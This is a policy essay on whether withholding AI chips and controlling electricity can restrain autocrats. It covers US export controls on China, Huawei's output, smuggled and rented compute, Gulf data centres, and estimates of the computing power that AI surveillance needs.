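The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. After the export controls of 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with them. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In April 2025, it required a licence for the H20. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025.

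In September 2025, BIS extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In November, after trade talks with Beijing, it suspended that rule for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

The biggest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of the H200 to China, which it had previously refused by default (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sellers had to certify that China would get no more than half as many chips as American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). They also had to document who used the chips and prevent resale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China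 more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A year of sales on that scale could therefore undo much of what the controls had achieved.

But Beijing itself restricted some H200 sales, as it had restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing also told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, but has since told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from the country's data centre market.

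China's government therefore gave up compute it could have had, presumably to protect its own chipmakers. If it will go without that compute voluntarily, Washington probably can't get it to relax its control over its citizens by threatening to withhold chips. China gave up less compute than this suggests, though, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

### How much Huawei can make

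Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times faster, so the gap in computing power is much larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei against 23 million for Nvidia. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software makes less use of the hardware.

Huawei's main problem is memory. About 750,000 of this year's chips use a slower kind that China can mass-produce. Another 510,000 use high-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles or smugglers, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and if Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

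On this evidence, restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools do more lasting damage than restrictions on finished chips. Smuggling more memory would help Huawei, but Epoch AI calculates that even if it obtained ten times as much from smugglers as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Even so, if Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of its 2028 output would be more than 1.4 million H100-equivalents, over 1.5 times what Huawei makes now.

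### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what Huawei can build with its own chips. Epoch AI had no official chip count, so it measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its servers could draw. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes.

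The Huawei Horinger data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they equal 81,000 H100s in computing power, and the servers have 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. The 35,000 Nvidia chips that G42 has approval to buy would slightly exceed Horinger's total computing power.

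The estimate is rough. Epoch AI checked it against the site's electrical substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. Neither figure shows how many chips are running. But Horinger would need 14 times its estimated computing power to match Colossus 2, and an error that large is very unlikely.

Horinger is still growing, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now. DeepSeek may have to wait for them, because 160,000 is half of all such chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 (320,000).

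### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about eight times Horinger's present capacity. The estimate combines two methods. For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases to get about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by what each probably sold, then added an allowance for sales that bypassed them to get about 700,000.

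Both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected, which is why Epoch AI's range is so wide. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute. Buyers may pay one and a half to two times the normal price for these chips. That markup is a serious cost for a company training a very large model, but a police force that needed a few hundred chips could easily afford it.

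Renting chips abroad is simpler. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without breaking American law, because the chips never entered China. BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

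Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew the chips were for a restricted use. The agency also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American buyers.

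BIS can now also control the use of chips after delivery. A foreign data centre needs permission before it starts serving restricted customers with chips it already has, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The restricted customers are companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries, which include China, Iran and Belarus but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. American officials could in principle use the same legal method against repression, by requiring permission before a data centre works for a secret police force, but they haven't done so.

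The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a Chinese video app can still rent chips abroad to choose what its users see. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

The main routes by which China gets compute are open to different kinds of pressure:

| Route | Estimated size, in H100-equivalents | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips | 880,000 in 2026 | The United States and its allies, in part, by withholding memory and chipmaking tools |
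| Smuggling | 660,000 by the end of 2025 | American prosecutors and officials in transit countries |
| Renting abroad | About 1 million in 2026 | The United States, if it enforces the November rule |
| H20 purchases from Nvidia | 220,000 before the April 2025 restriction | Either government |

The figures cover different periods, so they can't be added together. ServerNews takes the rental estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts all the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips would be a little over a fifth of that. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of the compute available to China, but a third of what China could use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters.

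### Slower models

Withholding chips has probably slowed China's leading developers, but by much less than the gap in hardware would suggest. The Institute for Progress finds that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Distillation, better engineering and the use of foreign chips help explain why Chinese models are not further behind. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

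The November rule could have a larger effect because it applies to chips that developers already rely on. ChinaTalk expects it to extend the United States' lead by six months if the Commerce Department enforces it, but doubts the department will. If Moonshot AI lost all its overseas compute, it might go more than a year between major releases instead of about six months, according to a person familiar with its operations. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, also reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, was late. The rule can hardly have caused much of that delay, since it was a week old and some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

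Chinese developers can also train on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. A cluster that size has less than half as many chips as Horinger. Analysts who spoke to Lin think Huawei may partly fill the gap in 2027, after Chinese models fall further behind.

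### Chips for running models

Running existing models is less demanding, because the work can be spread over many slower chips. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 Huawei chips only to run models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that running every AI service in China, from chatbots and video generation to surveillance, takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents working constantly. Since chips are idle much of the time, the country would need about 431,000. Huawei will make about twice that in 2026.

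That estimate involves a lot of guesswork, as ChinaTalk admits, and is probably too low by now. Huawei is short of chips for Chinese customers, which it would not be if 431,000 were enough. The controls contribute to the shortage by limiting what Huawei can make.

The chip shortage probably hurts companies more than the police. The Chinese government can tell technology firms whose chips to buy, and it can also give its security agencies priority. The November rule is likely to affect those agencies least, because police have good reasons not to process surveillance data in a foreign country. If Chinese companies lose a million rented chips, they will have to compete harder for domestic ones, and the government can decide which companies get them.

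### Whether repression gets any harder

These studies measure chips, megawatts and months of delay, so we can't tell from them whether the controls have made repression harder or the Chinese regime less secure. To find out, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese security agencies wanted, how many they failed to get, and what they couldn't do as a result.

Comparing repression before and after the chip controls wouldn't show their effect either. BIS introduced the first controls in October 2022, a few weeks before the blank-paper protests and the end of China's strictest Covid measures, so any change in policing around then could have come from the pandemic. Washington has also tightened and loosened the controls several times since, and smugglers and foreign data centres have replaced an unknown share of the blocked chips.

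The UAE can't provide the missing evidence, because Washington gave it more chips over this period and never threatened to withhold them over repression.

Chip controls also put less direct pressure on a ruler than an embargo on oil exports does, because an oil embargo reduces the income he uses to pay his soldiers. When the United States withholds chips from China, the Chinese government keeps nearly all its tax revenue and can still pay its police.

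The controls would matter more if automated soldiers and officials needed the most advanced models, as supporters of the entrenchment view expect. Slower development would then give citizens more time before their rulers could do without them. But on current estimates the delay would be months, or perhaps a year or two if the United States enforces its rules and stops reversing them.

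## Whether control of electricity strengthens a ruler

Most rulers have to import chips, but nearly all have a domestic electricity supply, and many own the companies that produce it. No foreign supplier can switch off a power plant inside the country, though some plants depend on imported fuel. If AI developers are short of power, a ruler who has plenty can attract their data centres or run more computers of his own.

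Electricity is also much harder to move than chips. A plane can deliver chips anywhere, but electricity needs lines and substations, and it must be used as soon as it is generated unless batteries store it. Building a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. It is usually easier to put the data centre near the power plant and send the data.

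Grid equipment does cross borders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for large transformers. Most are imported, and many critical parts come from China. China could therefore slow American data centres a little by withholding parts, although far more countries can make transformers than can make the EUV machines used to produce advanced chips.

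### Using more power to make up for worse chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs nearly twice as many calculations as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but draws about four times the power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* Rounding "nearly twice" up to twice, this is what each company's systems would need to match a 100-megawatt Nvidia installation:

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
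|---|---|---|
| Systems | 667 | 333 |
| Chips | 48,000 | 128,000 |
| Power | 100 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Price of the systems | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |

The extra 100 megawatts would cost about $44 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the extra $1 billion for hardware. Chinese industrial electricity is about 30% cheaper than American, according to Bank of America analysts cited in The Daily Star's *China’s power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Twice the energy at 70% of the price comes to 140% of the American cost, an estimate ruima also gives in *AI’s bottleneck is power*. Subsidies can cover the difference. Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*, relays a Financial Times report that China has cut some data centres' power bills by up to half.

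China has ample electricity to run inefficient chips, but it still has to make them, and it is short of chips. If they used as much power per unit of computing as the Horinger data centre, all the AI chips Huawei is due to make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about 2% of the coal and gas capacity China added in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.

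More power plants won't give the Chinese government more compute until it has more chips. The Strategist describes how local governments competed to build data centres under a national plan to move computing to the west of the country, where power is cheap, and left many idle. But if the chip shortage eased, China could start using new chips sooner than a country with a crowded grid.

### How much each country is building

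China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). That was 2.4 times as much as the United States generated, and China is adding capacity much faster. The American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration, as reported in WAM's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach record high in 2026* (2026).

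| | New capacity in 2025 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| China | 543 gigawatts | 1,500 gigawatts planned for 2026–2030 |
| United States | 53 gigawatts, including 15 of batteries | 86 gigawatts planned for 2026, including 24 of batteries |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.7 gigawatts of renewables alone | About 24 gigawatts under construction |
| Abu Dhabi | No comparable total | From 25 gigawatts installed now to 50 by 2050 |

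Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and most of the new plants are solar or wind. Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, Masdar, is building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and a very large set of batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, according to TAQA, the emirate's main power company. At that ratio, the 315 gigawatts of solar that China added in 2025 would supply about 60 gigawatts continuously. The real figure is lower because China is less sunny than Abu Dhabi. The same reduction applies to the American plans, since solar makes up half of them.

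China is also adding solar more slowly. It installed about 124 gigawatts in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). At that rate, it will probably install about half as much this year as it did in 2025. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours over the same ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That suggests China has power to spare, at least in some regions and at some times of day.

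The Gulf states are building far less than China, but they also need far less. Saudi Arabia's data centres had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, and the government wants 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. The 2030 target would be about 4% of the country's record peak demand of 77 gigawatts.

### Why speed matters more than price

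Developers care more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply. In the Carnegie model, even a three-month delay costs about $178 million for a 100-megawatt American site, and a year's delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Under the model's main assumptions, electricity takes less than 5% of the data centre's revenue, while the owner can't rent out any computing time until the site has power. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a site with power ready would find customers "whatever the power costs".

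A ruler therefore gains little by offering cheap electricity and has to offer it quickly instead. In theory, an autocrat is well placed to do so. He can direct state utilities, as Emirati officials can, and may be able to override local opposition and speed up permits, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Chinese government can. In Abu Dhabi, TAQA is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centres. TAQA owns the whole project, did not need approval in a local vote, and has already agreed to sell the power to another state company for 24 years.

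A ruler can give orders to his utility, but the utility still has to wait for equipment. In the Carnegie estimates, data centres in the UAE start running only two months sooner than American ones. India, which the V-Dem survey counts as an autocracy, is slower than the United States, largely because land disputes can delay a power line by years. In Saudi Arabia, a financier told Arab News that projects are held back by substations, transmission lines and connection times at particular sites, not by a lack of power plants.

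American companies also bypass their own grid by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. On-site power costs more than grid power and is getting harder to build as turbines run short. The manufacturer GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site generation, American timelines would be closer to Germany's.

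### What American voters did

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly every case. According to the news outlet Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes support the claim that needing public consent slows construction in democracies. But they are local, so a company that loses in one county can try another. Officials also learn from a vote how angry people are before electricity bills rise. An autocrat who assigns electricity by decree avoids the delay, but he may find out how people feel only when they protest.

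### Taking power from households

Many autocracies offer people cheap electricity, among other benefits, in return for staying out of politics. Asad froze electricity prices in 2011 when he feared an uprising. If data centres push up household bills or cause blackouts, the ruler is withdrawing some of those benefits.

In a hypothetical country, power plants can just meet demand of 10 gigawatts. If the ruler connects a 1-gigawatt data centre and promises it uninterrupted power, everyone else has 9 gigawatts instead of 10. If the cuts fall evenly, each household loses power for 2.4 hours a day. The state power company earns a few hundred million dollars a year from the data centre, which may not be enough for a ruler who worries about unrest.

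A rich state can avoid this choice by building the power plants first. The planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power. That is a quarter of the electricity the UAE consumed in 2025, based on the total in WAM's *UAE renewable energy capacity grows more than 63-fold in 10 years* (2026). An official says in The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026) that Abu Dhabi plans to spend more than 300 billion dirhams (about $80 billion) on utilities over the coming decades, partly for this reason.

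Even in the Gulf, data centres compete with households for electricity most on the hottest days. In a Saudi summer, cooling can take up to 35–40% of the electricity a conventional data centre uses, just when families are running their air conditioners.

### Bitcoin in Iran and Kazakhstan

Cryptocurrency mining is an earlier case of computers competing with households for cheap electricity. Miners run specialised machines day and night to earn new digital coins, so they look for the cheapest electricity. Like an AI data centre, a mine uses electricity to make money and needs very few workers.

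Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2019, and its government later allowed the use of licensed miners' coins to pay for imports, which helped it get around American sanctions. Subsidised electricity also attracted many unlicensed miners. After blackouts in the spring of 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned mining for about four months. He said licensed miners were using around 300 megawatts and unlicensed ones around 2,000. Peak demand that summer was over 60 gigawatts, so miners would have accounted for slightly under 4% of it.

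On a grid that is already short of power, 4% can mean longer blackouts. But drought had cut the output of Iran's dams, the weather was unusually hot, and low prices gave people little reason to save electricity. The government also had a motive to blame miners rather than its own neglect of the grid. In July, people in several cities protested against power cuts, and larger protests over water began in Khuzestan province. Mining probably made the cuts somewhat worse, but Iran would have had a serious shortage even without it.

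In Kazakhstan, cryptocurrency mining played a larger part in the shortage. Many miners moved there after China banned mining in 2021, and by August the country had about 18% of the world's Bitcoin computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The energy ministry said electricity demand had risen by about 8% that year, instead of the usual 1–2%. In October, emergency shutdowns at three coal plants left the country short of electricity, and the grid operator began rationing miners' supply.

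A rise in fuel prices triggered Kazakhstan's unrest of January 2022. The government had lifted the price cap on liquefied petroleum gas, which many Kazakhs use as car fuel, and the price roughly doubled. Protests began in the oil town of Zhanaozen and spread across the country, becoming a revolt against inequality and the political elite. More than 200 people died, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called in Russian-led troops. Cryptocurrency miners don't use this gas, so there is little reason to think they set off the protests, though the power cuts may have added to people's anger.

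Kazakhstan's experience is better evidence that taking away cheap energy can endanger a regime than that computers can. It also shows how a ruler's allies can profit from cheap power. After the unrest, the authorities closed more than a hundred cryptocurrency mining operations and linked some of them to the brother of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. President Tokayev was then removing Nazarbayev's relatives and allies from positions of influence.

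During the unrest, the government also shut down the internet, which cut miners off from the Bitcoin network. A ruler who sold computing to foreign customers would likewise lose business whenever he shut down the internet to silence his opponents, unless he exempted the data centres.

Large AI data centres are easier for a ruler to control than cryptocurrency mines because they can't be hidden. Iran never knew exactly how many mining machines it had, since people could keep them in a warehouse or a bedroom. A government can decide whether to connect a large data centre to the grid, but if the centre causes blackouts, everyone will know whom to blame.

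### Drones and missiles

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is also easy for an enemy to find. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged it too. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Several Emirati banks had outages at the time, but it is unclear whether the strikes caused them.

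The strikes badly impaired two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the UAE. Six months later, Amazon told customers it couldn't restore data kept only in one of those two groups or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain was more than Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

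The official who spoke to The National said the war had damaged none of Abu Dhabi's power and water assets and had not interrupted the public supply of either. If that is right, plentiful electricity did not protect the computers that were using it.

The war also slowed shipping. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, fell sharply in March, according to The Nation's *Drones strike three AWS data centres in UAE and Bahrain*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that disruption at the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah made it harder to bring in building materials. The UAE's main attraction is speed, so a blocked port can do it more harm than expensive electricity. If the war slowed Emirati projects by 18 months, the UAE would drop from first to fourth in the Carnegie ranking of ten countries.

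In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, and showed its location on a map. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE is now revising its plans (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Most of the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread around the country instead of being built on a single campus of ten square miles. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

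Spreading out the data centres would leave no single target, but each site would need its own substation, power lines and guards. That would probably reduce the UAE's advantage in speed. The computers the state itself relies on should be easier to protect, because a few megawatts of servers for the army or police fit inside a mountain much more easily than 5 gigawatts do. The state would still need copies somewhere else. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that a government that runs its own data centre, unlike Amazon, may have nowhere else to move its work. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that local officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. A ruler who kept his secret police's files abroad in this way would have to trust a foreign government to leave them alone.

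## How much computing power repression takes

AI running on a few megawatts of servers could read everything that a country of 50 million people writes, but it couldn't replace the country's civil service. So whether withholding chips can restrain a ruler depends on whether he wants AI to watch people, persuade them, or replace the soldiers, police, officials and workers he relies on.

The four views disagree about which of these tasks matter. Replacement matters most in the entrenchment view, while the supplier-leverage view holds up only if the important tasks require more chips than a ruler can quietly obtain. In the diffusion view, all of these tasks become cheap for everyone. In the regime-politics view, cheaper surveillance changes little as long as people still have to make the arrests.

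### Reading what people write

Suppose the police want a language model to read everything those 50 million people write, at 5,000 tokens per person per day. That is about 3,700 English words, far more than most people write, so it leaves room to include earlier messages for context. The model has 30 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) and performs about two operations per active parameter for every token.

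- **Text:** 50 million × 5,000 = 2.5 × 10^11 tokens a day
- **Computation:** 2.5 × 10^11 × 2 × 30 billion = 1.5 × 10^22 operations a day
- **One H100 at 35% use:** 10^15 operations a second × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds = 3 × 10^19 operations a day
- **Chips needed:** about 500

Those chips and their servers would draw less than a megawatt. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $13 million a year, or about 26 cents per person. The 35% figure assumes that the model processes text in large batches and outputs a very short verdict. Each chip would process far less text if the model had to write a report on everyone.

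For China's 1.4 billion people, the same system would take 14,000 H100s, about a sixth of the computing power in Huawei's Horinger data centre.

Governments already use parts of such a system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which detects banned material online and monitors the people who share it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI does much of the online censorship in China. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, so a small website doesn't need its own chips. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that the companies still depend on people for political and cultural judgement. They also found that most commercial models can't monitor Uyghur or Tibetan well,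 because the market for those languages is too small. The Chinese government is paying for models that can monitor these languages well.

### Watching video

Video takes far more computing power than text. China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025). At that rate, the country of 50 million would have 25 million cameras. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds with the same 30-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens a frame, would take about 430,000 H100s.

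The table assumes that a face-recognition program uses 100 billion operations per frame, compared with 60 trillion for the language model. It leaves out the resources needed to store and decode the video.

| What the police run, for 50 million people | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| A small text filter with 1 billion active parameters | 17 |
| The 30-billion-parameter model reading all text | 500 |
| The same, with a model ten times larger rereading the most suspicious 1% | 550 |
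| The larger model reading all text | 5,000 |
| Face recognition on 25 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 700 |
| The 30-billion-parameter model looking at 1% of those frames | 4,300 |
| The 30-billion-parameter model looking at all of them | 430,000 |

China would need 12 million H100s to do the last of these for all its cameras, more than twice the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates it has for all purposes. But few of those frames need closer analysis. Weber notes that cameras and drones in China often run small AI programs on the device, which can pick a wanted face out of a crowd and send only the result to a data centre.

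Larger models let police ask questions about footage in ordinary language, including about things nobody programmed a camera to find. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, considers this the interesting new development. Chinese police can use DeepSeek's models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie. With the full 30-billion-parameter model, 500 H100s would need almost seven hours to go through one hour of footage from 200,000 cameras. More chips would give police faster answers, which could matter a great deal during an uprising.

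The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that using AI to analyse footage from 100 million cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens. Other prices give very different totals. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union puts AI analysis at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, or $88 billion a year for the same cameras, though that price probably covers closer analysis than six frames a minute. Stanley also cites the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that a Google model could analyse his 68,000 photos for $1.68. At that price per image, Patel's total would be $8 billion.

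Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold every year, which would bring it from $30 billion to $30 million in three years. If it fell threefold a year, which is closer to several estimates of AI's efficiency gains, it would still be over $1 billion by then.

### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's police got results with much less computing power. In 2017 the city had 160,000 cameras, of which just over 3,000 were connected to face recognition, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023). On the assumptions above, checking one frame a second from each of the 160,000 cameras would take fewer than 50 H100s.

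Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police began using the cameras to detain people before they could protest. Of 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations, 28 understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

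Some of the companies behind the system used Nvidia or Intel chips. Both chipmakers say they halted shipments to Russia in March 2022, but customs records showed that imports continued until October, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. The detentions also continued. A system this small can run for years on the chips it already has.

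Software doesn't seem to be a large expense either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024) describes a Russian project to identify threats and check people for disloyal behaviour. The project had a budget of about £93 million over three years, and about £2 million of that went to licences for one company's recognition software.

### Did surveillance AI reduce protest?

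Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) tested whether face recognition reduced unrest in China. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. This let them compare prefectures, the administrative divisions below provinces, in each quarter.

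They first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more AI, using fixed effects (separate baselines) for each prefecture and quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 more events in a quarter, was followed by an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in AI purchases the next quarter, or about 0.7 more contracts.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection to police budgets. They combined 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

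Testing whether the AI then reduced unrest was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. So the researchers asked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that already had more AI:

Unrest = b1·AI + b2·Weather + b3·(AI × Weather) + baselines for each prefecture and quarter

AI is the amount of AI the local police had bought up to the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations (b2). With one standard deviation more AI, this effect changed by −0.23 (b3) to 0.69, a fall of about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as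 public hospitals and schools, so differences in local governments' wealth or enthusiasm for technology are unlikely to explain the result.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because, although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI a prefecture owns isn't. The basic estimate of b3 was only marginally significant, though it became firmer when the researchers allowed for differences in population. Prefectures with more cameras and AI together also had more unrest in average weather, presumably because police buy more of them where unrest is common. Fewer protests don't necessarily make a regime safer, and the researchers don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

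The rise in dissent that the China Dissent Monitor recorded doesn't contradict this result. These police forces bought their systems by 2019, before today's large language models existed, so the surveillance AI with the best evidence of reducing protest is a kind that needs few chips.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, and the study found no sign that these purchases were rising before the unrest. Mature democracies didn't show this pattern, and neither did sales of other advanced technology. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but governments that are tightening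 control may buy AI as one of many measures. The study doesn't test whether the imported systems reduced protest.

Surveillance can also work without arrests. After Americans learned in June 2013 how much internet traffic the National Security Agency was collecting, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites this drop to support a mathematical model of how openly people choose to dissent. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things equal, because Russia's newer filtering equipment inspects internet traffic more deeply. The two countries differ in other ways, so actual levels of self-censorship may not match the prediction.

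### Simple systems, serious harm

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government and police systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They followed each system from the first idea to its present use, through ten stages, and looked for features that helped officials coerce people or escape oversight. They concluded that a system doesn't need highly capable models to enable authoritarianism.

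The police platform in Xinjiang combines many databases and uses advanced image recognition, but according to investigative reports, people were chosen for detention using simple rules. In Moscow, police used the metro's facial-recognition payment system to find protesters, and by 2022 they had detained 141 people this way.

The systems didn't need to be very accurate either. Israel's Lavender system, which recommended people in Gaza as military targets, had an error margin of 10%. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, checking only that the target was male. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's welfare fraud detector, after audits found bias.

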